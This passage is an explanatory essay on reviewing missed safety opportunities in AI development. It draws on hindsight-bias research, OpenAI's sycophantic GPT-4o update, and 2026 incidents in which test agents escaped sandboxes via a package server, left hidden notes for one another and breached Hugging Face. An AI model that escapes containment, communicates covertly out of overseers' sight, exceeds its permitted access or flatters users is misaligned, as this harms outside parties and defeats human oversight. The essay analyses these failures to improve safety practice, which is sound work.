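# Learning from missed safety opportunities in AI development, and how incidents are reviewed

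## What counts as a missed safety opportunity

An organisation misses a safety opportunity when it has a chance to reduce risk and does not take it. Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly have such chances. They miss one when, for example, nobody fixes a weakness that an engineer reported, or a team drops a test to keep a launch date. Usually no harm follows. Occasionally something goes badly wrong afterwards, and people search old emails to find out who knew about the risk and what acting on it would have required.

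Much of the recent interest in missed safety opportunities dates from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies said that some of their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes are possible. The systems involved were agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. Knowing how such systems are developed helps to show where somebody could have stepped in.

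### From training run to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day. Its weights are the numbers, billions or more, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out random. During a training run, which can take months on thousands of specialised chips, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the predictions. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Many of those tasks now require the model to work as an agent, so it can be running programs and sending requests over a network while still in training, long before any customer uses it.

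Developers can reduce risk before the run by deciding whether to start it and which tools and network connections the agent gets. During the run, they can watch what the agent does, save copies of the weights to fall back on, and stop the run.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. To learn how much a model could help a hacker, testers have to let it hack something, often with its usual safeguards turned down. They do this in a sandbox, a set of test computers that is supposed to have no route to the internet or to the company's own systems. Governments have begun to take part in testing. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that a US federal centre for AI standards is to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White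 House completed a voluntary framework for testing hacking ability. An evaluation lowers risk only if the company acts on the results, by adding a safeguard or waiting before it proceeds.

Staff at the company usually get the model before the public does. They use it to write code and run experiments, sometimes giving it access to internal systems, so its permissions matter. The security of the weights also matters, because anyone who copies them has the model.

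Deployment means putting the model to use, normally by releasing it to customers. A company can open access in steps, filter requests, and withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. How to monitor a model after release is still unsettled. NIST (2026), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, collected open problems from three workshops and a literature review and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

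The stages overlap in practice, and a pause creates another decision about whether to restart. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA described the main concern as agents not yet deployed, with reduced safeguards, and other high-risk systems that the public cannot use. One of the practices gives the decision to named senior leaders. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises it, a company should assess the risk before a training run, evaluation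 or deployment, and start or resume only when its leadership is satisfied. Most of the missed opportunities worth arguing about occur at one of these points, when somebody could have delayed the work.

### Four tests

After a disaster nearly everything looks like a missed chance, so the term needs a strict definition. A missed safety opportunity is an action that the organisation could have taken but didn't, and that, judged on the information available at the time, would have reduced risk without unacceptable drawbacks. That information must have included a warning or some other reason to act. The action need only have lowered the risk, not prevented the harm.

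The last two tests can be written as inequalities. Let *p* be the probability of harm if nobody acts, *q* the probability if somebody does, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of acting. The action lowers risk if *q* is smaller than *p*. As a first approximation, its cost is acceptable if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is larger than *C*. People rarely write these numbers down beforehand, which is one reason they argue about them later.

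Suppose a company is about to put an agent through hacking exercises. The day before, an engineer notices that one machine in the sandbox can reach the open internet, and tells the head of the project in writing. Closing the route would take an afternoon, but the head of the project starts on schedule with the route open. This case passes all four tests. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of getting out and doing $5 million of damage with the route open, and a 0.1 per cent chance with it closed, then closing it reduces the expected damage by 0.019 × $5 million, or $95,000, for one afternoon of an engineer's work. Leaving the route open is a missed opportunity even if the agent never tries to use it.

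Suppose a company is a week from releasing a model when an outside tester reports that in 3 of 400 runs, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The tester proposes six more weeks of evaluation, but the company releases on time. It had a written warning and could have waited. But three runs are weak evidence, and more testing lowers risk only if the tests can detect the problem and the company would change something when they did. Waiting would also have cost the company six weeks of sales. It is doubtful that this was a missed opportunity, and a reviewer who calls it one should say which estimates that judgment depends on.

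In a third invented case, an agent escapes through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program. A free alternative did not have the flaw. Switching was possible and cheap and would have worked, but the case fails the second test because nobody had a reason to switch. However, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Anyone who has read that advice has a reason to put a second barrier behind the first, even without knowing which program has a flaw. Since the agencies published it, a company that relied on a single barrier has found it harder to say that it was surprised.

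The loss *L* also has to include other people's losses, because a company that counts only its own will reject too many precautions as too expensive. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half of those incidents reached an outside party. The executive puts the true number at over 80, but that tally is harder to check.

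### How it differs from an error, an accident, an incident and a near miss

An error is an action that does not go as the person intended, or a plan that could not have achieved its aim. Some missed opportunities come from errors, but others may not. The project head in the sandbox case may have read the message, understood it and chosen to put the schedule first, which would not be an error in this sense. Many errors are also not missed opportunities, because they give no warning and nobody had a chance to prevent them.

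An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. "Incident" is a broader term for an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. These are all events, whereas a missed opportunity is something people left undone, usually earlier. An incident may follow several missed opportunities or none.

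The official American definitions are narrower. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight, and they may be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not lead to a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An event can count as a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company.

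*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives a good example. Anthropic had a model fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. The department received 20 visa applications this way in May and August, all of them incomplete. It processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. The model had left the practice environment for a real one without being hacked or told to do so, which in Hoefer's view looks a lot like a control incident. If a network rule had blocked the first submission, the event would have been better described as a near miss.

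An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without any break-in. NIST had already proposed a similar split in slides from May 2026, between "AI under attack" and harm from misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to include this split in the agency's main incident guidance, as a Part A and a possible Part B.

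If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies do not count it as a control incident, because they treat the agent's actions as instructed. This exclusion is contentious. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar calls it a blind spot, and for the victim it surely is one, since the damage is the same. But the separation makes sense for deciding what to fix, because an agent that obeys a stranger probably needs a different remedy from one that oversteps unprompted. The broader definition of an incident covers both.

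*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much wider definition. Developers would write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, and an incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that case. A bad evaluation result could therefore be an incident even if there was no escape and no harm. This definition helps catch trouble early, but it removes the distinction between an incident and a warning, which reviewers need when they ask whether a company heeded its warnings.

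### Five kinds of missed chance

The most obvious kind of missed safety opportunity is a warning that nobody acts on. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) recounts a recent case at CISA that didn't involve AI models. A security researcher, Guillaume Valadon, found keys to CISA's internal cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. He tried the contractor, then a CISA reporting platform meant for a different purpose, then a journalist, and CISA became aware of the problem only when the journalist inquired on 15 May 2026. The warning apparently hadn't reached the people at CISA who could have replaced the keys, but the agency was responsible for its own reporting channels and admitted that they "were not well defined". Perhaps the real missed opportunity came earlier, when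 CISA could have set up a reporting address that somebody read.

A test that nobody ran is easy to overlook because it leaves no bad result behind. Anthropic attributed its summer incidents mainly to failures in operations and in the software around the models. According to TechRadar, one cause was a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. One request from inside the sandbox to an outside address would probably have exposed the connection. If nobody sent one before the runs began, a very easy test was missed.

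An organization can also miss a safety opportunity by postponing a protection it knows it needs. Help Net Security reports that CISA lost time in May because it had no response plan for incidents on GitHub or in the cloud and had to write one during the incident. This counts as a postponed safeguard if someone at CISA had already recognized the need for a plan. If no one had, the case is weaker, although a cybersecurity agency could be expected to recognize that need.

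Failure to fund safety research is the hardest kind of missed opportunity to blame on anyone. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October 2026 that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson adds that the new federal guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. Research into when such monitors fail therefore seems clearly worth funding, but any single project might have found nothing, or found something useful too late. This makes the third test nearly impossible to apply to one rejected grant. It is fairer to ask whether the whole research budget made sense given what the company knew about its risks.

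The last kind is delayed disclosure. Prompt disclosure can limit further harm by letting victims respond and other developers check their own systems. A delay counted from the incident includes the time before the developer knew about it. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar reports that nobody detected it for 72 days, which runs to 28 September, and the department heard in early October, according to Hoefer. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew there was anything to disclose, and the larger failing was in monitoring. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of another breach. That figure is also counted from the event, so by itself it does not show how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow disclosure.

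Each of these cases raises four questions. How can people judge a missed chance fairly once they know the outcome? Does regret change what people and organisations do next? How should a company review a missed chance, especially when an AI agent acted? And what should a company do when it has only one try, so any lesson would come too late to use?

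## Judging a past decision by what was known at the time

Reviewers know how a past decision turned out, which the people who made it did not, and this knowledge can distort a review in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, which leads a reviewer to overestimate how likely the harm looked beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew, and it can happen even when the reviewer knows the exact odds. In a review of a disaster, both biases usually make the people in charge look worse.

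### What people think they would have predicted

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know well, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of four possible endings as the true one. Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, so most of these students read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

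Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, with 80 to 100 students in each version. This allowed 24 such comparisons, and in all of them the students who had read an ending gave it a higher average chance than those who had read none. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

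Rating an ending as more likely after learning that it happened isn't necessarily a mistake, since how one war ended can teach somebody how such wars tend to go. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. On average, they still rated it 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students who did not know the ending. Those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. A reviewer has a similar task, because they also have to work out what somebody else could have expected.

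Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account of the war was about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those who read no ending. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". People who search old emails after an incident have the same problem, because a message that was one complaint among dozens now looks like the warning.

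Asking the decision-makers what they thought at the time does not solve this. In one study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their predictions weeks or months later. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the bias in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect size, *d*, of 0.60. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the bias. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* adds that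 Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment from 1977, with 608 participants and a *d* of 0.40.

The two failures are a good reason not to rely on exact figures such as the 10.8 points. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the bias exists, because researchers have found it in a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original paper.

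### The same decision with a different ending

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether outcomes still affect people's judgment of decisions when everyone agrees on the odds. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor went ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, successes scored 0.70 points higher than failures.

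The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions of a case and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher.

In another of their experiments, 40 people rated choices between simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man took a guaranteed $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. People rated his choice at 15.1 on average if the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. So they also judged a choice by how the rejected option would have turned out. This is a worry for anyone studying missed opportunities, because they are all rejected options.

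*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision higher when the surgery succeeded, and the effect was large (*d* = 1.10 when the doctor made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did). Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and even they rated successes higher (*d* = 0.64). Most of the others thought it should count, so they might not consider their ratings mistaken. Neither experiment had a group that heard no outcome, so it is unclear how much a death lowers the rating and how much a success raises it.

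Experienced professionals also judge a decision more harshly when its outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper's report of a meeting where Cheney discussed the work. The proportion of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

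Some of that shift may be reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence when the reviewer knows less than the decision-maker did, and a permanent injury might suggest that the anaesthetist did something worse than the case summary mentions. But 30 points is a large shift to base on an injury alone. Cooper also reports that pairs of reviewers who independently judged the same files agreed only slightly about cases with temporary injuries, so relying on one expert's opinion of whether a decision was acceptable would be unwise even without the bias.

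*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning reviewers about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Sezer and colleagues (2016) that reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before anyone gave a rating. They also cite research suggesting that senior medical staff show less outcome bias.

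The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. A company can remove everything dated after the decision from the file and give the file to somebody who has not heard what happened, perhaps mixed in with files on releases that went well. This is hard once an incident has been in the news. It is easier to write down the estimated risk and the reasons for it before each release, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later.

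### When a delay is worth its cost

Reviewers also need a standard for what the decision should have been. For a release, a simple one is to delay when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

This rule is the cost test from the previous section, with delay as the action and the reduction in risk written as *p* × *r*. Here *p* is the probability of a serious fault, given the evidence available at the time, and *r* is the share of the loss that a delay would avert. Normally *r* is well below 1, because a delay may not lead to a fix. The rule leaves out the value of other information that may arrive while the company waits. That value matters most when a decision cannot be undone.

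Suppose a delay would cause a loss of 1 unit, a serious fault would cause a loss of 20, and delaying would avert half of the loss from a fault. The company should delay if *p*, the probability of a serious fault, is above 1 / (20 × 0.5), or 10 per cent.

Suppose also that about 2 per cent of updates have a serious fault, and that the expert testers say they are uneasy about this one. If testers are uneasy about 80 per cent of faulty updates and 10 per cent of sound ones, they are 8 times as likely to be uneasy when an update is faulty. This number is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' theorem the company multiplies the odds of a fault by it. The odds rise from about 0.020 (2 to 98) to 0.163, which is a probability of 14 per cent, so the company should delay.

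Testers who complain more freely give a weaker signal. If they are uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones, the ratio is 3, and their unease raises the probability that an update is faulty to 6 per cent. The company should release the update, because with these costs the decision changes at a ratio of about 5.4.

Now imagine that two companies, one in each position, both release faulty updates that cause their users the same harm. A reviewer who looks only at the outcome cannot tell the two decisions apart. The company with the 6 per cent risk made a sound decision and was unlucky, while the company with the 14 per cent risk made an unsound one, even though its release would have caused no harm about six times out of seven.

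Hindsight bias can easily erase the difference. Fischhoff calculated that reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and that the increase tended to be larger for unlikely outcomes. Doubling the odds raises the 6 per cent risk to about 11 per cent, which is over the threshold, so a reviewer with average hindsight bias would condemn the sound release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

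On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for users' mental health. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

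The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a score that steers the model during reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

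Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions without real users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other people's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

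Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

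OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". In the commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, independent software developer Willison (2025) considers the biggest miss to be OpenAI's decision to follow its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' concerns.

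OpenAI monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to list their known limitations.

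Given what OpenAI knew at the time, the good test results should have counted for little in the decision to release the model. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to train the model, and OpenAI also uses such ratings in its A/B tests. A flattering model would probably pass such a test as easily as a sound one, so the likelihood ratio of a good result was close to 1. The same is true of offline evaluations that did not measure sycophancy. Only the testers' unease could have changed the estimate of the model's sycophancy much.

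How much the testers' unease should have changed OpenAI's decision depends on how often they felt the same way about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI's two statements don't include that figure. They also leave out how many testers were uneasy, exactly what they wrote, whether anyone proposed a delay of a particular length, what the downsides of a delay would have been, and any estimate of how many users were harmed.

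These gaps can change the answer. With the invented costs used earlier and a 2 per cent starting risk, a delay was right if the testers' unease had a likelihood ratio above 5.4. But testers who can't say what is wrong may not find it in an extra week. If a delay would have averted only a fifth of the loss, the ratio would have had to be above 16. If it would have averted half the loss and cost half as much, a ratio of 2.6 would have been enough. OpenAI had some warning and could have waited, so the release may well have been a missed safety opportunity, but the public record doesn't settle it.

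OpenAI wrote after the rollback that, looking back, the testers' comments "were hinting at something important". Because of that timing, its judgment is not independent evidence. Fischhoff's students likewise found the facts that fit the ending more relevant once they knew the ending. The testers' original notes, compared with their notes on earlier updates, would be better evidence.

### "We could not have known"

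Judging people only by what they knew can excuse companies that didn't look for problems. A company that runs few tests and keeps few notes will have few warnings on file. Its estimate of *p* stays low, every release passes the rule, and after each incident the company can truthfully say that nothing had suggested a problem. If reviewers accepted this defence, companies would have a reason not to test, because a rival that tested thoroughly and found a worrying result would look worse.

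An organisation is also responsible for what it chose not to find out. A reviewer can judge a decision not to run a test by what the company knew when it made that decision. Fischhoff thought it unfair to castigate people for errors in fallible systems, provided that somebody admits the fallibility and does something to improve the system. Baron and Hershey note that judging by outcomes makes more sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. A company that cannot produce any record of its reasoning should probably get less benefit of the doubt.

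This does not make every missing test a failure. In the earlier example, a test might flag 80 per cent of faulty updates and 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 updates, 2 are faulty, and the test catches 1.6 of them on average. Delaying those averts 16 units of loss. The test also flags 9.8 sound updates, which brings the total to 11.4 delays at one unit each, so the company comes out 4.6 units ahead. The gain per update is about a twentieth of the cost of one delay. If a delay lasts a week, the test is worth running only if it costs less per update than about eight hours of delay. A test that flagged just 1 per cent of sound updates would be worth nearly a day. A company can also use the same test on every later update, which spreads the cost of building it.

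Hindsight bias can affect judgments about missing tests. After an incident, the one test that would have caught the fault seems obvious, and people forget the dozens of others someone could have proposed. A reviewer should ask what reason there was to choose that one. OpenAI had several reasons to test for sycophancy. The Model Spec, its published guidelines for its models' behaviour, already discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk, and the company was adding a reward signal that could favour agreeable answers. The missing sycophancy test is therefore a clearer missed opportunity than the decision to release, because the case for building it did not depend on correctly interpreting a vague feeling in the last days before launch.

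## The warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

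Because there were several warnings, the case raises the question of how much harm a different decision would have prevented, which is harder to answer than whether one decision was reasonable. Nobody can observe what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, but reviewers can estimate it and check the estimate against the rest of the timeline.

### The test and the package server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

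The sandbox had no direct internet connection, so OpenAI let agents install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and agents could write files to it. They used those files to leave notes for one another. They also exploited flaws in the server to make it send requests to websites for them.

Both habits began during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It attacked Artifactory, failed to get out, and happened to write a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found similar notes the next day and began adding their own.

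### 26 May: a team sees agents on the internet

By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using tips from the message board. Others got out the same day through WebCache, a service that gave some tasks limited web access, and used Hugging Face account keys that people had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team this was or what it did next.

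The team could have told the security staff, which would have taken a message and perhaps an hour of somebody's time. The security staff could then have limited what Artifactory could fetch, at the risk of breaking some software installations, or asked for a pause in training, which would have left expensive chips idle.

A pause in May could have changed the models' behavior as well as closed a hole, because the models were still being trained. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed its infrastructure during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that they were sometimes rewarded for it. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model trained while the first board was open. Earlier action might therefore have produced a model less inclined to attack anything. A pause in late June would have had less of this benefit.

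Some staff may have raised more general concerns before the breach. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

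### 27 June: an alert, and advice to carry on

On 26 June agents exploited another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They apparently did not notice the new administrator accounts, since OpenAI first reports finding such an account on 5 July.

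A port sweep alone would have been weak evidence of a problem, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. But Artifactory belonged to OpenAI and was not a target in the test, and agents in separate runs were not supposed to communicate. The responders correctly diagnosed the activity but still treated it as tolerable.

They could have stopped the run, checked the server's list of administrators, and made sure that whoever handled the next alert knew about the message board. Checking the list would probably have taken minutes. Stopping the run would have delayed the results and wasted some computing time, although OpenAI has not published a figure for either. It has also not said how many similar alerts its on-call staff received that month or how many proved harmless. Those numbers would help a reviewer judge the staff's advice fairly.

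### 5 to 7 July: a compromised server and a quick restart

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an account, repositories and plug-ins that nobody had authorised, and concluded that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they started a rebuilt server, blocked the flaw and removed the shared credential from new research tasks. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

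This was a substantial response, but the leaders in charge of it did not know about the message board or why it mattered, even though the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. The leaders were therefore repairing a compromised server without knowing that agents in separate runs had been helping one another to escape.

OpenAI could have waited to restart until somebody had read the preserved files, which presumably included many of the agents' notes. It could have restarted with the necessary software already installed and no access to Artifactory. It could have run its existing monitors on these evaluations, since it already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

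These were the most disruptive precautions of the summer so far, because they could have delayed every cybersecurity evaluation for days or weeks. They would still probably have been less disruptive than the response to the breach, when OpenAI paused some training of its latest models. But the leaders did not know on 7 July that a breach was coming, so a fair reviewer would multiply the disruption from that response by the probability of a breach that the leaders could have estimated at the time.

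Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about a day after the restart. By that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

### 11 to 20 July: the breach and the slow discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's own servers. They later went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

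Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the company's monitoring inadequate and notes that it learned of the breach a week late. Once the attack started, staff could have stopped it only if somebody or something had been watching the agents, so the decision that mattered was the earlier one to run these evaluations without the monitors.

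Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI could also have searched its own network records for traffic to Hugging Face, probably in a few hours. This is a weaker example of a missed chance, because few companies that read about a break-in elsewhere would suspect their own software. But OpenAI had more reason than most to do so, because its hacking agents had taken over a server two weeks earlier.

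By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, but a search might have prevented some of what happened inside OpenAI on 19 July. At 12:03 UTC that day, a tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine running their container.

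On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two while dealing with its own break-in. According to Willison, this is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day.

### But-for causation

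The usual first test of whether a failure caused some harm is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the failure. For a missed opportunity, this means imagining that somebody took the missing action while everything else stayed the same. If the team in May had raised the alarm, and OpenAI had properly isolated its agents as a result, the breach would not have happened. The team's silence would then be a but-for cause.

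The but-for test breaks down when several failures were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose two engineers each leave open a different route from a sandbox to the internet. An agent escapes through one, but would have used the other if the first had been closed. Correcting only one mistake would not have kept the agent in, so the test implies that neither mistake caused the escape. One solution is to ask what would have happened if both engineers had closed their routes. Another is to count a failure as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm.

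On 26 May agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox through both Artifactory and WebCache, so closing one route would have left the other open. In early July OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But less than two days after the new server came online, agents had found another way out. Since fixing the known flaws in July did not prevent the breach, fixing them in June probably would not have either. Stopping the evaluations until OpenAI had built a better sandbox is much more likely to have prevented it.

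When several people could each have prevented the harm, every one of their omissions passes the but-for test, and a reviewer could blame the entire breach on each one. These claims can all be true, but adding them up would count the same breach several times. To estimate what OpenAI lost by missing all its chances, a reviewer needs the probability that at least one would have worked.

### Four chances to stop the breach

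A reviewer can start with one chance to prevent the breach and break it into steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on 27 June a better procedure would have had an 80 per cent probability of bringing the alert to somebody with the authority to act. Suppose also that this person would then have had a 70 per cent probability of stopping the evaluations, and that the evaluations, once stopped, would have had a 70 per cent probability of staying off until OpenAI had fixed the sandbox. The probability of preventing the breach is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 per cent. Writing the numbers down lets a critic see which step to dispute.

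Now suppose that there were four chances before the breach (26 May, 27 June, 5 July and 7 July), and that each was 40 per cent likely to stop it. If they were independent, the probability that at least one would have worked is

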